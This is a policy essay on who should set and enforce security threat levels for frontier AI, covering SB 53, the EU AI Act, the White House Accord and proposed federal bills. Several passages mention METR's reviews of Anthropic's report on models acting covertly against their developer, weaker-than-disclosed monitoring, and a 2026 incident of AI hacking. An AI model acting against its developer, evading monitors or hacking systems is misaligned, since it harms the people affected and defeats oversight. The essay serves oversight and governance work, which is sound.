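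Heron, the invented model that moved to Class 3 when its developer connected it to an automated laboratory, shows how the terms would apply. The developer could remove most of the added danger from ordinary users by disconnecting the laboratory the same day. But a thief could connect a stolen copy to another laboratory, so the weights would still need Class 3 security. Suppose they have only Class 2 security. As interim measures, the developer cuts access from 500 employees to 20 and deletes spare copies. It promises hardware limits on outgoing data by day 60 and an attack test by day 75. If the testers still get the dummy file out, the developer has 15 days to fix the weakness and pass another test before Heron goes offline.

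## Deciding who sets the level and who enforces it

The deferral terms proposed above require that someone other than the developer set the threat level and that an official be able to suspend a model whose safeguards fall short of it. No regime in force in December 2026 meets both conditions. American state laws hold large developers to safety policies they write themselves, and the White House's agreement with six companies is voluntary. The EU's regulator can order a model off the market, but each company chooses which attackers its security is meant to stop.

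### Who decides now

| Regime | Who chooses the attacker | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, helped by published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | State officials, in much the same way | Civil penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | State officials and an independent auditor | Civil penalties |
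| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, in its "security goal" | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| White House Accord | The companies | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its own board | Nothing specified |

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois added a mandatory independent audit, which advocates sought unsuccessfully in the other two states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The second column of the table may therefore change little as more states legislate.

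The numbers in California's law describe harm. A developer can work out whether its model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries without deciding how capable an attacker its safeguards must stop, such as a teenager or a crime syndicate.

The EU comes closest to setting a threat level. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. If the AI Office rejected a company's security goal as too weak, it would in effect set a level, but only for that company, and other developers might never learn what it was.

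### What California's law makes binding

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The developer chooses the framework's content but must then comply with it, and only the attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

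This gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that its weight security will stop ten professionals with $1 million, and another promises "robust" security. If a test team with those resources steals a dummy file from both, the first developer has probably broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A legislature could remove much of this incentive by requiring every framework to specify the attacker's skill, money, time and access, even if developers chose the figures.

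A developer can also lower its own level without anyone's approval, though it has to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's May 2025 decision to exclude more insiders from its threat level would presumably have been lawful under SB 53.

The incident rules have a larger gap. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied a Class 3 model, that provision would not require the developer to tell the state until the theft had led to death or injury. Amendments to an earlier version narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

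SB 53 handles marginal risk better than the companies do. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds no risk just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's AI safety law didn't apply to OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The state still conducted a formal investigation into the incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced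 models without the safeguards needed to protect the public adequately, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide what "adequately" meant without a stated threat level to compare the safeguards with.

### Auditors hired before the standards exist

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

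- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it doesn't specify an attacker. It also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

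On 3 December each company agreed to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

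These deadlines are in an awkward order because each company will choose an auditor a month before the standards have to exist. The auditor could usefully help write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work. If the company writes them alone, the auditor can confirm only that the company meets a minimum it set for itself.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair because an auditor who has checked hundreds of password policies may not know how to run a month-long jailbreak attempt.

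The federal government has set one level of its own, based on what models can do. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities. The government asks participating developers for access to models above the threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. The threshold also doesn't specify what kind of attacker a model above it must withstand.

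The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the U.S. Commerce Department, also evaluates models before release, by agreement with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, May 2026).

### What METR could and could not establish

METR's work on Anthropic gives some idea of what outside auditors might achieve. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had based this argument on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

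The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. This distinction is useful to a regulator because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities has to be checked again whenever the models improve. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

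The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but had little means of finding out what the evidence left out.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret, even when every review is honest. Suppose six of ten reviews are favourable and four are damning, and companies veto three of the damning ones. The public then sees seven reviews, six of them favourable. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work.

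METR had far more access for two assessments it published in November. It again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

The extra access made the assessment better informed but harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still report the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. A regulator could solve this problem by requiring the reviewer to send it the unredacted version, and this requirement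 is the main thing a government can add to private review.

None of these assessments tested whether a human attacker could steal Anthropic's weights or get past its classifiers. An auditor judging compliance with a design-basis threat needs permission both to review documents and to attack the safeguards.

### Competing proposals for a federal rule

Anthropic has been promoting a bill under which the government could block a model's release if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect their independence (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico).

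A power to block releases would go well beyond the state laws. But almost any capable model carries some risk of contributing to 50 deaths, so the decision would depend on how likely those deaths must be to justify blocking a release and on how well the safeguards work. Without a specified attacker, two registered evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would have a clear reason to hire the more lenient one.

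Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards". No covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) adds that NIST would update the standards regularly and write separate ones for open-source models. This framework has the most obvious place for a government-set threat level, because a measurable safeguard standard more or less has to specify what the safeguard is measured against. However, it is an outline from a member of the minority party and doesn't specify a level.

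Twenty organisations and several individuals made a similar request to Senate leaders in September. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they ask that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, and that audits be mandatory and independent. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might get more work from mandatory audits.

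OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, override the state versions, and strengthen CAISI. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It is probably the easiest of these proposals to pass, since developers already comply with much of it. But the state laws let developers choose which attacker to defend against, so copying them into federal law would extend that gap nationwide.

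Congress could also station federal examiners inside the largest developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at power plants. Examiners on site every day might notice a forgotten copy of a model's weights that an annual audit would miss. They might also come to share the company's views, and the company could present their silence as approval. Without a written threat level, examiners could report what they find but would have no firm basis for calling it a failure.

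A combination seems better than any of these alone. Congress would decide how much harm is tolerable, and NIST would choose the attacker that safeguards must withstand, using written criteria and advice from the intelligence agencies. Independent teams would run the tests, and a separate official would have the power to halt a model. As GAO advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the staff who analyse threats shouldn't also collect the industry's comments.

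### The case against federal mandates

The best argument against a mandate is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. For this reason, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later rules, such as California's annual summaries of AI incidents, the first of which can come no earlier than January 2027.

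Some states wrote a dam classification into law and never updated it. If Congress put a threat level of "$20,000 and thirty days" into a statute, it could easily fail to update that too.

The argument is weaker against a threat level that an agency can revise every year, because the developer can still choose how to stop the attacker. For engineered pathogens, incident reports may also arrive too late.

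Some officials have a broader objection. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN (2026)). At the Accord's signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Regulation does hold back innovation. A six-week delay to a model that would have sped up medical research could lead to deaths too, and a threat level set far too high would cause many such delays. But Sacks's claim covers only unnecessary regulation, so opponents of a specific rule still need to explain why it would be unnecessary.

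A government that wants companies to police themselves might write a weak standard, and developers could then use compliance as a defence when something went wrong. I think this is a better argument against letting federal law override state law than against having a federal standard.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. KPMG (2026) warns that some state AI laws may already face challenges under another executive order, 14365. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also pre-empts city and county rules on the same subject, so California has itself argued for uniformity.

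That argument applies fairly well to threat levels. A developer usually has one security system for its weights, and a thief who copies them in Oregon can use them anywhere. If fifty states each specified a different attacker, the developer would have to run fifty sets of tests for little extra protection, since it would have to build for the strongest attacker anyway.

The coalition wants Congress to set a floor and let states go further. Its signatories worry that weaker federal laws would replace strong state ones. A floor would also let a state act if the federal agency stopped updating its level. But one state could in effect set national policy, because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for that state.

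The dispute is easier to resolve if pre-emption depends on what the federal government has already done. Congress could wait to override state threat levels until a federal level is in force and someone is testing safeguards against it, and it could leave state rules on reporting and whistleblowers in place. OpenAI's sequence is riskier because it would remove the states' power to set a level while federal law still left that choice to developers.

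### Gaps between regulators

Moving to a state with weaker rules wouldn't help a developer much, because SB 53 defines the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, without mentioning where they are based. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard.

There are quieter ways out:

- A developer with less than $500 million in revenue owes no framework, even if its model is as capable as a larger company's.
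- A developer that keeps a model for internal use doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. If it is a large one, it must still send the state confidential summaries of the risks.
- SB 53 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

But as long as a developer can rewrite its own framework, it has little need for any of these.

A more serious danger seems to be that each regulator will assume another is checking. Suppose a flaw in a developer's security would let one administrator copy all of a model's weights. California has a summary of the company's risk assessment, CAISI has tested what the model can do, and the Accord's auditor has confirmed that the monitoring software runs. None of them has a clear duty to hire a team to try to steal the weights, and each could reasonably believe that one of the others had looked at theft.

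SB 53 could make this worse by leaving California responsible for enforcing incident reporting without seeing the reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is equivalent or stricter. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law, and the office must withdraw the option if the standard no longer qualifies. These protections are sensible, but the federal standard doesn't have to require that reports go to California.

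A handover rule for AI could prevent a repeat of Edenville's passage from FERC to Michigan with a clause like this, in which the 180 days are a placeholder:

> A regulator may stop enforcing this requirement only after another regulator accepts the duty in writing. The stricter of their two threat levels applies until the new regulator completes its own test. The old regulator must transfer its unredacted evidence, all open deadlines and the date of the first failed test. It keeps its power to suspend the model for 180 days. If the new regulator adopts a lower level or stops testing, the duty returns to the old regulator.

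The written acceptance identifies who is responsible on any given day. A state can't impose the last sentence on the federal government, so Congress would have to include it in any law that pre-empts the states. The new regulator needs staff with the right clearances before the transfer, or nobody there will be allowed to read the evidence it receives.

### The powers enforcement needs

SB 53's fines are too small to deter a large developer. If the attorney general won penalties for half of all violations, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $500,000 to the company. Even for the smallest developer that must publish a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Unlike Boyce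 Hydro, a company of that size could pay the fine and still afford to fix its safeguards.

A fine cannot recover stolen weights, so a regulator also needs the power to intervene before a theft. The federal government's order over Fable 5 in June showed that an order to withdraw a hosted model can work within days. But a power that covers only releases would come too late to prevent theft during training, so the regulator should also be able to order a developer to take weights offline, delete spare copies or pause a training run. The rule should specify in advance which test result justifies each order. Michigan had no such rule for a breach at Edenville.

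Access is harder to arrange. To judge whether a developer could stop a state-backed group, an examiner may need to know which techniques that group uses, but much of this information is classified, so an ordinary audit firm can't see it. In its proposal for Executive Order 14409, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers for funding. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the government.

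The regulator could publish the resources it assumes an attacker has and keep the intelligence behind that assumption secret, as the earlier sample clauses would allow. Cleared examiners would see both, and would need the right to inspect systems without notice, interview staff and commission test attacks. A developer's security team should learn which techniques it failed to stop, so at least a few of the developer's employees would need clearances too. Otherwise the examiners could fail a company without being able to tell it what to fix.
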